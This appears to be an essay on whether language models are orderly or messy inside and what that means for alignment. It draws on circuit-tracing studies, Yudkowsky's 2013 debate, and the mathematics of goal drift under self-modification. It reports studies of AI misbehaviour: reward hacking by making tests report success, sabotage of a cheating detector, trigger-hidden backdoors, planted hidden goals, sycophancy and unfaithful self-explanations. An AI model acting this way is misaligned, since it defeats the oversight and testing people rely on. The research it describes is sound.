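The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by intervening in the original, which gives much better evidence than a plausible graph. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

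### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because most people know what a clean method looks like. To add 36 and 59, children learn to add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which gives 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that computes its last digit.

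The approximate path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature then feeds one for sums near 92.

The last-digit path doesn't use the size of the numbers. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is being added to a number ending in 9, and it supports answers ending in 5. It works like one cell of a memorised addition table. The two paths then combine, and both support 95.

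Neither path carries a 1, because the estimate makes carrying unnecessary. If m is the estimate and d is the last digit, the method amounts roughly to this:

answer = the number ending in d that is closest to m

Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so for a sum a + b the method is right whenever |m − (a + b)| < 5. Here m is 92 and d is 5. The nearest candidates are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away. (The real features raise and lower the chances of many answers at once, and some of them work at other levels of precision.)

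When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but it ended in 8, as if the model were adding 9 and 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91. The same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the account is right in outline but incomplete.

The memorised table looks like a crude trick, but a network of this kind needs some such intermediate step. A simple neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a neuron has to detect pairs of digits that sum to 5, and write its total for the digits a and b as

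f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

where p and q are the contributions of the two digits and c is a constant. Then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because both sides contain the same terms. If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one total on the right must then be positive too, so the neuron also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. Some of what looks like a kludge here is a result of what the network is made of.

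The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method, including carrying the 1. But when they traced the features behind the 95 in that conversation, they found the same approximate and last-digit paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to do sums through one process and to explain them through another, by imitating explanations in its training text. Yudkowsky worried about getting explanations through the AI partly because its goals would distort them. Here the explanation was wrong even though the model had no apparent reason to mislead anyone.

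The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 where there is no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of volume 36. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the model were a collection of separate tricks, it would probably have needed one for sums, another for tables and another for citations.

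### One algorithm or many heuristics?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes the arithmetic of language models as a "bag of heuristics". In this account, individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the two numbers or the result, such as a value that falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided. The model gets the right answer when enough of these neurons raise that answer's score.

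Small networks can be much tidier. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one performed modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) summarises their finding that the network had turned addition into rotation about a circle. For example, with ten numbers on the circle, each step is 36 degrees. Adding 5 and 7 means turning 180 degrees and then another 252. The total of 432 degrees is one full turn plus 72 degrees, or two steps, so the answer is 2.

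The network does this with trigonometry. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/n, n is the number of positions on the circle and k is a whole number. A standard identity then gives the cosine of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. It uses several values of k at once, so a wrong answer that scores well for one value usually scores badly for another. Nobody programmed this method, though it looks like a mathematician's design.

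In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) showed that such a circuit can also be reused in another model. They trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and reverse-engineered its method. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model was accurate and used the inserted circuit for both operations.

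These networks did only arithmetic, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar in three mid-sized language models. The models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a position along a line with positions round several circles. To add two numbers, they combine the two helices into one for the sum. In one of the models, GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted the parts involved into those that build the helix for the sum and those that read the answer from it.

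So researchers have described the same ability both as a bag of heuristics and as a single geometric algorithm. The two descriptions overlap a good deal, because a number's rough size is a position along the line and its last digit is a position on a circle of ten. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for sums that begin with particular digits, and the circles do not explain those.

The number of features is also hard to reconcile with a tidy algorithm. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Anthropic's researchers found 2,931 features that were prominent on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The method taught in school needs only a table of 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Many of the features probably do something routine, such as registering that the text is about numbers, but the large number of them still needs explaining.

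A network can give correct answers whether its internal computations are orderly or messy. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. In the gradient-trained version, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't match any meaningful feature. Kumar and colleagues called this a fractured, entangled representation and suggested that large models may have it too. Their experiment cannot show that, because a network trained to draw one picture is under no pressure to learn general concepts, whereas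 a language model has to reuse what it learns across billions of passages.

### A workspace that many circuits share

The strongest evidence for order across a whole model appeared in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ they calculated

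J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers that the model holds at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, for the same position or a later one. The fraction is a table of how much each number in the final list changes when each number in the earlier list changes slightly. E is the average over positions and over a thousand prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves an internal state's general tendency to make the model say a given word, now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the small set of representations it picks out the J-space.

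This lens let them see steps that the model never wrote down. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. As the model wrote the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

The researchers also tested whether these representations matter more than others by splitting the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part carried only 6% to 7% of the variance, a measure of how much the representations differ from one concept to another. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and swapped in part of the representation of a different sport before it answered. The new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest.

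When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still speak fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, grammar and the recall of simple facts do not involve the J-space either. The J-space is a common format that many circuits can write to and read from. A sensible engineer might have included such a format on purpose, but this one emerged in training without being designed. This counts against the view that a language model is just a collection of unrelated tricks.

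But the J-space, the part the lens can read, never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. The rest may be orderly too, and variance does not measure how much of the computation a part does. The lens also returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it directly finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the underlying structure only approximately.

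### What the graphs leave out

The addition example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their method does not explain the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. It copies them from the original model and treats them as fixed.

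The substitute also fails to reproduce some of the original's activity, with a normalised error of 21.7% in the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers add this missing activity to each graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post, points out that these nodes often account for a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. The method therefore tends to explain least when conditions change, which is when people most need to know how a system will behave.

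These results would look the same whether the unexplained part were messy or a tidy mechanism that the tools cannot detect. The tools can also make a computation look simpler than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested Lindsey and colleagues' type of substitute on a toy logical problem with a known solution. The substitute produced the right outputs but misrepresented how the network computed them, replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual penalty for using too many features encouraged this mistake. The paper offers preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

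The mechanisms the researchers did find are better evidence of mess. Lindsey and colleagues report that several mechanisms working in parallel are "the rule, not the exception". In the Dallas example, the model reasons from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

In a more worrying case, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model to score highly with reward models that had known biases, including one in favour of chocolate in recipes. When they asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered chocolate. Most of the support for that answer came from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which training had connected directly to chocolate. Features representing the biases, which the researchers had expected to be responsible, contributed less, but suppressing them still changed the answer to vegetables. The model's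 general aim and the direct connection to chocolate both produced the same behaviour, so someone who found the connection could easily have stopped looking before finding the aim.

### Do concepts become clearer as models improve?

Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, had a conjecture about how the readability of models changes as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which he warned was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are harder, because they have only confused versions of the concepts they need. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and recognisable. Beyond human ability, they find concepts that work better than ours and are increasingly alien.

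Results from 2025 and 2026 give some support to the idea that concepts become clearer as models become more capable. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents many ideas the same way across languages, and does so more than a smaller, less capable model. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models tended to be better at holding a concept in the J-space when told to.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) made the related claim that different networks converge on similar representations as they improve. It tested this by comparing which items each network places close together. Agreement between vision models and language models rose as the models became more capable, but only to about 0.16 out of 1. Even complete agreement would not mean the representations were readable, because two networks can have the same messy representations.

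The features Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku were often richer and more abstract than those in the less capable 18-layer research model, but they captured less of what the model was doing. The substitute for the research model had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%, while the one for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. A larger substitute might close the gap, so this is not strong evidence against Olah. It does suggest that people could recognise more and more of a model's concepts while the part they can't explain also grows.

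The prediction about alien concepts is much harder to test with these tools. Researchers label a feature when they recognise what its examples have in common, and the Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that there is a word for. An alien concept would probably end up as a feature nobody could label or as part of an error node. So researchers find many human concepts in models partly because those are the concepts their tools can detect. Yudkowsky remarked in 2013 that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess without reasoning anything like him, and the two-path method of addition shows that even a modest model can do a familiar task in an unfamiliar way.

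### What would full understanding take?

Many interpretability researchers now compare their work to biology. On Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations described AI models as complex systems whose mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. Lindsey and colleagues also draw the comparison, noting that the principles of evolution are simple but the organisms it produces are intricate. Biologists understand a lot about cells and can cure many diseases, yet they cannot predict everything a cell will do. If the analogy holds, people may understand language models well enough to find and fix many faults long before they can rule out undiscovered ones.

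A full account would need to explain the attention patterns and the error nodes, and researchers would need a way to check that a graph shows how the model actually reached its answer. It would also have to cover the whole model instead of one prompt at a time, which is difficult because of superposition. When researchers calculate the connections between features directly from the weights, they find strong links that don't affect what the model does, because the linked features are never active together. Anthropic's researchers got a map in which most connections made sense by limiting it to two-digit sums. Others are trying to avoid the problem by training networks to be readable from the start.

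Even a correct description might be too big to use. Lindsey and colleagues called the complexity behind even simple responses "massive" and said that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seemed able to describe the mechanisms faithfully. They judged the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful model is aligned and controllable. The Jacobian lens has since made some unspoken reasoning easier to see, but it leaves most of the network's activity unexplained.

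Yudkowsky's lucky case required only readable concepts and a few high-level goals that people could find. The closest thing to a readable goal so far comes from the model that Anthropic's researchers trained to please biased reward models. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 dialogues they tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. But the researchers knew what to look for, because they had planted the goal and had trained their substitute network on documents that described it.

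## Why would a messy design be hard to align?

The researchers who found that planted goal knew what they were looking for. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, so developers judge its aims mostly from its behaviour. The 2013 conversation contains three arguments that a messy system is hard to align. People cannot add safety to it afterwards, their tests tell them little about how it will behave in new situations, and nothing in the world corrects its values if they are wrong. A fourth argument, from software engineering, is that a small change to one part of an entangled system can affect distant parts. Since 2025, researchers have tested this directly in language models.

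### Adding safety afterwards

The first argument starts from what Yudkowsky called "freedom of means", the freedom he allowed in the less critical parts of a Friendly AI. His clearest example in the transcript published by Open Philanthropy is a component that searches for mathematical proofs. A checker can verify every line of a finished proof and reject a bad one however it was found, so the search can be as messy as the builders like, as long as it isn't a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its sandbox.

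He was much more nervous about a component that produces policies directly, for instance by varying them, running them in simulation and keeping whichever worked best in the last thousand runs. If that component also influenced how the system modified itself, he thought people might need another 50 years of research to get anything useful out of it, and he would still be scared of it.

If a system's parts were unconstrained from the start, any of them may be shaping policy, and nobody can tell where a goal should go. In a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Yudkowsky compared adding safety to an AI that was never designed for it to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm. Fox and Sotala had argued in the post that a 10% chance of complete safety was worse than a 40% chance of a method that was itself only 40% safe. They were right on those figures,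 since the second option gives a 16% chance of safety. Yudkowsky replied that people who are content with 40% never study the problem closely enough to discover that the true figure is near zero. Both the 40% and the near-zero figure are guesses, and the only reason he developed in that comment concerns errors that accumulate as a system modifies itself.

He made a fuller case in two dialogues about computer security. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional explains how to protect a file of passwords. A worried programmer encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk, and a very worried one hides seven keys in seven places. But the computer can still reconstruct every password, and an attacker who has bypassed the file system to read two of the keys can probably read the other five the same way. It is better to store only a hash of each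 password, a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. The computer can then check a login by hashing what the user types and comparing the strings, so the designers no longer have to assume that nobody can read the file.

On this view, a system's safety rests on a story about why it is safe, and that story should need as few assumptions as possible. As an illustration, if each assumption had an independent 98% chance of being true, a story that needed all of five assumptions to be true would hold with a probability of about 90%, while one that needed all of 50 would hold with a probability of about 36%. Securing a kludge patch by patch may add many assumptions, since each patch works only if its author was right about the parts around it.

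MIRI's dialogue also explains why ordinary debugging would not find the weak points. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion a second would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. The security professional adds that any process that selects strongly for unusual outcomes, hostile or not, will reach states that accidents never would.

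The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, concludes that robustness cannot be added afterwards, because everything exposed to an attacker matters, and so does everything those parts interact with. According to the dialogue, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, does less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code with the same care. The security professional expects a new kind of secure system to take at least 50% longer to build than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less, and calls this very optimistic.

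Not everyone accepts that AI resembles computer security. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say that their work will destroy the world, but the complaint is reasonable. A more specific objection is that attackers adapt to defences and training does not. Attackers will study a filter that stops 99% of new attacks until it stops hardly any, but if a training method gives models good values 99 times in 100, gradient descent won't search for a way round it. Users do attack finished models with prompts, but in that case the model is the target.

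Arbital's *AI safety mindset* already allows for some of this objection. It describes the task as configuring a smarter-than-human AI without making it adversarial, so if all goes well there is never an opponent. The critics are right that this makes alignment less hopeless than defending a bank against every thief in the world. But the point about selection still holds, because training selects very strongly for reward and will find a flaw in the reward even if nothing is trying to find one.

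Steinhardt's more practical reply was his sliding scale, on which people can add safety later if they do more technical work. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because someone would have to persuade the people building AI to start again. Present language models are a fairly good test of this, since developers add most of the intended behavior after pretraining. These models work well enough for a very large number of people to use every day, which is more than the comparison with Google Maps and chess would suggest. But developers still don't have what Yudkowsky wanted, a known place in the system where they can check what the goal is.

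### What a clean test record is worth

If developers can't inspect the goal, they can test the behaviour, and statistics can put a figure on how far a clean record supports a prediction about further trials of the same kind. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing 1,000 in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The value of p that makes this chance 5% is:

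p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a system gets through 1,000 trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3%, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A rate of 0.3% is still high for something people use constantly, since a million uses would include about 3,000 failures. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

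The bound also lapses when the situations change. Suppose that 2% of the situations a system meets after its release are of a kind that never came up in testing. The tests put no limit at all on failures in those, so the bound for the whole becomes:

0.98 × 0.003 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.023

This is nearly eight times the original bound, and even an infinite number of tests of the old kind would only lower it to 2%. If a system gains abilities that let it act in new ways, the untested share may be much larger.

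This arithmetic is the same whether or not the system is messy. A clean design helps because people can understand why it works, so they can trust merge sort, for example, on a list nobody has tried. With a kludge, they have only its track record, which may depend on conditions that nobody thought to write down.

Bird and Layzell describe an extreme case in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate at a steady 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the timing. He left the design to a computer, which generated wiring patterns, tested each on real hardware by setting a grid of electronic switches, scored the output, and bred new patterns from the best. The score rewarded closeness to the target frequency, but randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also had to reward strong output, even if it was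 only noise, to get the search started.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to score well. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and a switch that happened to be open supplied the very high resistance a receiver needs, though nobody had thought of the board or the switches as parts of the circuit.

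The successful oscillators were odd too. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included the stray electrical effects the experimenters expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. Some oscillators worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when the experimenters set them up again, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped when he unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because it had been their path to earth.

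The radios exploited a loophole in the score, which could also happen in a search over tidy designs. The soldering iron case is a different failure and better evidence about messy designs, because those circuits did what Layzell wanted and passed every test, but depended on a feature of the room that no engineer would have allowed to matter. Bird and Layzell note that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would lose whatever advantages the unconventional designs have.

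Steinhardt replied to this kind of worry that a system so dependent on its test conditions would never become capable enough to be dangerous. The world changes constantly, he argued, so an AI that copied whatever had worked the last 10,000 times, without any check on its robustness, would break down well before it became superintelligent. His example of robustness was the brain, which generally keeps working if part of it is removed, since hardly any decision comes from a single place. Yudkowsky answered that a brain copes with conditions that varied while it was evolving, plus a few more by accident. He expected the step to superintelligence to change many conditions that had never varied before.

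Bird and Layzell's comparison with biology gives Steinhardt some support. They write that organisms in stable surroundings evolve efficient specialisations, and that general solutions appear only in organisms whose surroundings vary a lot. The oscillators evolved on one bench, whereas a language model trains on text about nearly everything, and models do handle requests that nobody has made before. But whatever a system is trying to do, it needs this kind of robustness to stay competent. Yudkowsky said he was afraid of failures in the programmers' understanding of the AI, not failures in the AI's model of the world. An AI can keep functioning however many things its programmers misunderstand about it.

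### Errors that the world corrects

Behind that answer is a claim about the difference between beliefs and values. In the simplest textbook model, an agent chooses the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is how highly it scores that outcome. If P is wrong, the agent gets outcomes it did not expect, and it can use Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) to revise P. Bayes' rule does not revise U, and an agent with a wrong U gets the outcome it expected and scores it highly.

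A care-home assistant that wrongly believes a resident likes tea will find out when the cup comes back full. If it values quiet residents over healthy ones, however, it may find that sedatives work just as it predicted. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality bites back" against false beliefs, and the sound parts of a system can expose the faulty ones. But if something altered 10% of the utility function, he argued, the other 90% would not make the error obvious.

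Steinhardt asked why values had to be so different. A designer could give an AI the goal of doing what certain people want, and the AI could then correct its mistakes about what they want as it would any other factual mistake. He mentioned programs that watch an expert drive and infer which kinds of ground the driver prefers, from smooth road to no road at all. Yudkowsky was unimpressed because programmers had already sorted the ground into types. He agreed that values could depend on learned facts, but said somebody would have to build in that dependence explicitly. He expected this to be about 10% of the work, and the other 90% to be making sure the dependence kept working as the AI improved itself.

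They then argued about whether an AI would learn the right concept at all. Yudkowsky thought that an AI learns a category on its own when the category helps it predict things. It could learn about electricity this way, but not whether a patient in a persistent vegetative state is still a person, because it can predict everything that will happen to the patient without deciding that. He expected an AI to learn what makes people say yes, including every way of fooling them.

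Amodei objected that a crack addict's brain activity is very different from that of someone living a fulfilled life, and that an AI dealing with people over a long period might need to know the difference. Steinhardt thought an AI would predict people better if it distinguished between the reasons they might agree with it, such as having thought it over, having responded to an emotional appeal, or having had their cortex zapped. What he called his "actual desires" would be one of perhaps a thousand such categories, and he conceded that the AI might not treat that category as special.

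Language models have mostly supported Steinhardt and Amodei's view on the narrower question. A model trained to predict text can explain the difference between a contented resident and a sedated one, and why it matters, though nobody has given it a definition of contentment. Developers rely on this ability when they use one model to grade another's answers against written rules. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to be excellent at learning concepts without supervision, but doubted that they would have any natural ability to get moral concepts right. Models well short of superintelligence handle moral concepts about as well as many people do, at least in everyday cases.

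But a network can contain a concept without acting on it, as Steinhardt himself had said. Training has to connect the concept to the network's behaviour, and it can connect the wrong one. Something very like this happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The model could presumably still tell honest advice from flattery, but its rewards had shifted towards what people approve of. The correction came from outside the model. Evidence from the world corrects a model's beliefs, but people have to correct its values, and they can do so only while they can notice the error and still have the power to fix it.

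### Small changes with distant effects

The last of the four arguments is that "changing anything changes everything", as Google engineers put it in their work on technical debt. If this applies to a network's values, a developer could damage them while training the model for some unrelated purpose. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without any warning. None of the examples mentioned ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving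 users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, which is probably the fairer figure.

Two control experiments help explain the result. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause. The cause seems to be what the answers imply about an assistant that would give them. The researchers also trained a version that behaved badly only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would probably have passed the model.

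Later work made the effect stronger and easier to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the same group found a single direction in one model's activations that accounted for much of the bad behaviour. Removing that direction from other fine-tuned versions of the model, including some trained on different data, made them much less misaligned.

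Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a "toxic persona" feature that had been most active on text by morally questionable characters and became more active after the bad fine-tuning. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

A lesson about code can turn into a general one because training tends to find the easier solution, and the general lesson can be easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, compared two things a model could learn from bad advice on one subject, either to give bad advice only on that subject or to give bad advice in general. The researchers could produce the narrow version only by adding a penalty for any change in behaviour on other subjects. The general version was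 more stable and fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights.

This complicates the argument from entanglement. A local change did have distant effects, but it had them because the network was orderly. The model seems to have something like a common representation of bad conduct, covering insecure code, medical malpractice and contempt for humans, and training on insecure code changed all of it. The kluge that Muehlhauser imagined, with a separate algorithm for each job, might well have confined the damage to its programming module. Yudkowsky wrote on X in February 2025 that he wouldn't have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things were becoming tangled together in a central preference. If so, training a model to behave well in one area should also improve its behavior in others.

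Safety training may improve a model's behavior in some settings but not others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks from the company's own training environments, for example by making a test program report success when the code had failed. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. After standard safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have seen excellent results, but those results would have been useless for bounding how often it misbehaved as an agent.

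The same researchers found a simple remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model kept cheating, but the misalignment that spread to other tasks fell by 75% to 90%. This fits the control experiment with the security class, since in both cases the behaviour stayed the same and only its meaning changed. It also shows how little anyone could have predicted from the list of training tasks, because one sentence in a prompt prevented most of the spread.

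Like the brain in Steinhardt's example, networks are also less fragile than the argument suggests. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer with little loss of performance. They can also fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks, then add all the resulting weight changes to the original to get one model that does every task. Either operation would break a cryptographic protocol. So entanglement makes a small change dangerous only when the change affects something many behaviours share, and developers can't yet reliably tell in advance which changes will.

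### Which of the arguments need a mess?

The argument about values would apply even to the cleanest design. An AI with a transparent utility function and perfect reasoning would be no better than a messy one at noticing that the function was wrong, and might be more dangerous because it is more competent. Transparency would still help people, who could read the function before switching the system on.

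Testing has limits for every system, but a clean design gives developers a second source of confidence that a messy one lacks. Most of this disadvantage comes from the system's learned internals. A developer could remove every redundant filter and outdated prompt from around a language model and still be unable to say how it will act in a situation that nobody has tested.

Emergent misalignment would be a problem for any learner that generalises well, because it comes from the same sharing of concepts that makes a model useful. The argument about adding safety afterwards depends most on messiness, because it is about systems with no identifiable place for a goal. Yet developers have changed how such systems behave after building them. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the second premise, unless their methods will stop working at some higher level of ability. Yudkowsky thinks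 they will, mainly because he expects systems at that level to be rewriting themselves.

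## Would a kludge keep its goals when it changes itself?

In January 2013, in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a sloppily designed AI to lose its goals even if it started with good ones. If every self-modification has a separate chance of warping the goals, he argued, they are almost certain to be warped over a billion modifications. He described the gist of Friendly AI as ideas such as the need to avoid a chance of failure that recurs with every change, rather than as perfect safety.

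### A billion changes

Let p be the chance that one change corrupts the goals, and suppose that it is the same for every change and does not depend on how the others went. The chance that the goals survive n changes is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The approximation works when p is small, and it shows that only the product of p and n matters.

| Number of changes (n) | Chance of corruption at each (p) | Chance that the goals survive |
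|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

Yudkowsky wrote that "any" independent chance of failure per change would make failure almost certain, which is true only if the changes never stop. If the chance were one in 100 billion, a system would probably get through its billion changes. But to establish so low a rate, testers would need about 300 billion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real changes.

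He therefore wanted methods with no recurring chance of failure. He thought these might be possible because self-modification starts on a computer chip, where operations are highly deterministic. For example, a program can copy a file that states its goal and compare the copy with the original bit by bit. A trained network has no such file. Developers can copy its weights exactly, but any further training changes them, and nobody can say which weights must stay the same to preserve its goal.

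### Testing the assumptions

Other people in the thread attacked nearly every part of this argument. One pointed out that p could fall, because an AI that is becoming more capable can use its new abilities to make each change more carefully than the last. If p starts at 1% and halves with each change, the chance of surviving an endless series of changes is at least:

1 − (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + …) = 0.98

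So the system keeps its goals with a probability above 98%, however many changes it makes. But p, the risk at each change, has to fall fast enough for the sum of the risks to stay finite. If p falls only to 1%/2 at the second change, 1%/3 at the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the chance that the goals survive tends to zero. The decline is so slow that the chance is still about 81% after a billion changes. The same commenter also imagined an AI that accepts a risk of one in 10 billion at every change to save computing power. Its goals would have a 90% chance of surviving a billion changes and almost no chance of surviving a trillion.

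An AI has a motive to be careful when it changes itself, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. This motive would lead it to protect whatever goals it has at the time, including corrupted ones. As one participant remarked, an AI "done sloppily" may not have a goal system in the strong sense this reasoning assumes, in which case it would have nothing definite to protect.

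Another objection was that the failures cannot be independent. Either the AI's way of changing itself has a flaw, which will keep causing trouble, or it does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that corrupts the goals in 1% of changes, and a 90% chance of no flaw. The average risk is 0.1% per change, and if the risks were independent, the goals would survive 1,000 changes only 37% of the time. Because the risks all depend on the same flaw, the goals would actually survive about 90% of the time. A clean record is also more reassuring in this case, because after 100 changes without a failure, the chance that there is a flaw drops from 10% to about 4%.

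This is a good reason to be less pessimistic about an unexamined design, but it does not make a design that has the flaw any safer. Yudkowsky's phrase "conditionally independent" allows for this, since it means that a given design faces the risk again at each change. Dependence between changes can also increase the risk, because a change that damages the part of the system that judges later changes makes each of them more dangerous.

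The formula also assumes that nobody ever repairs a corrupted goal. One commenter thought it wrong to assume that a bug would persist through a billion versions without anyone's finding it. If something restores the right goals with chance r at each step, then over a long period the system has the right goals for this share of the time:

r / (p + r)

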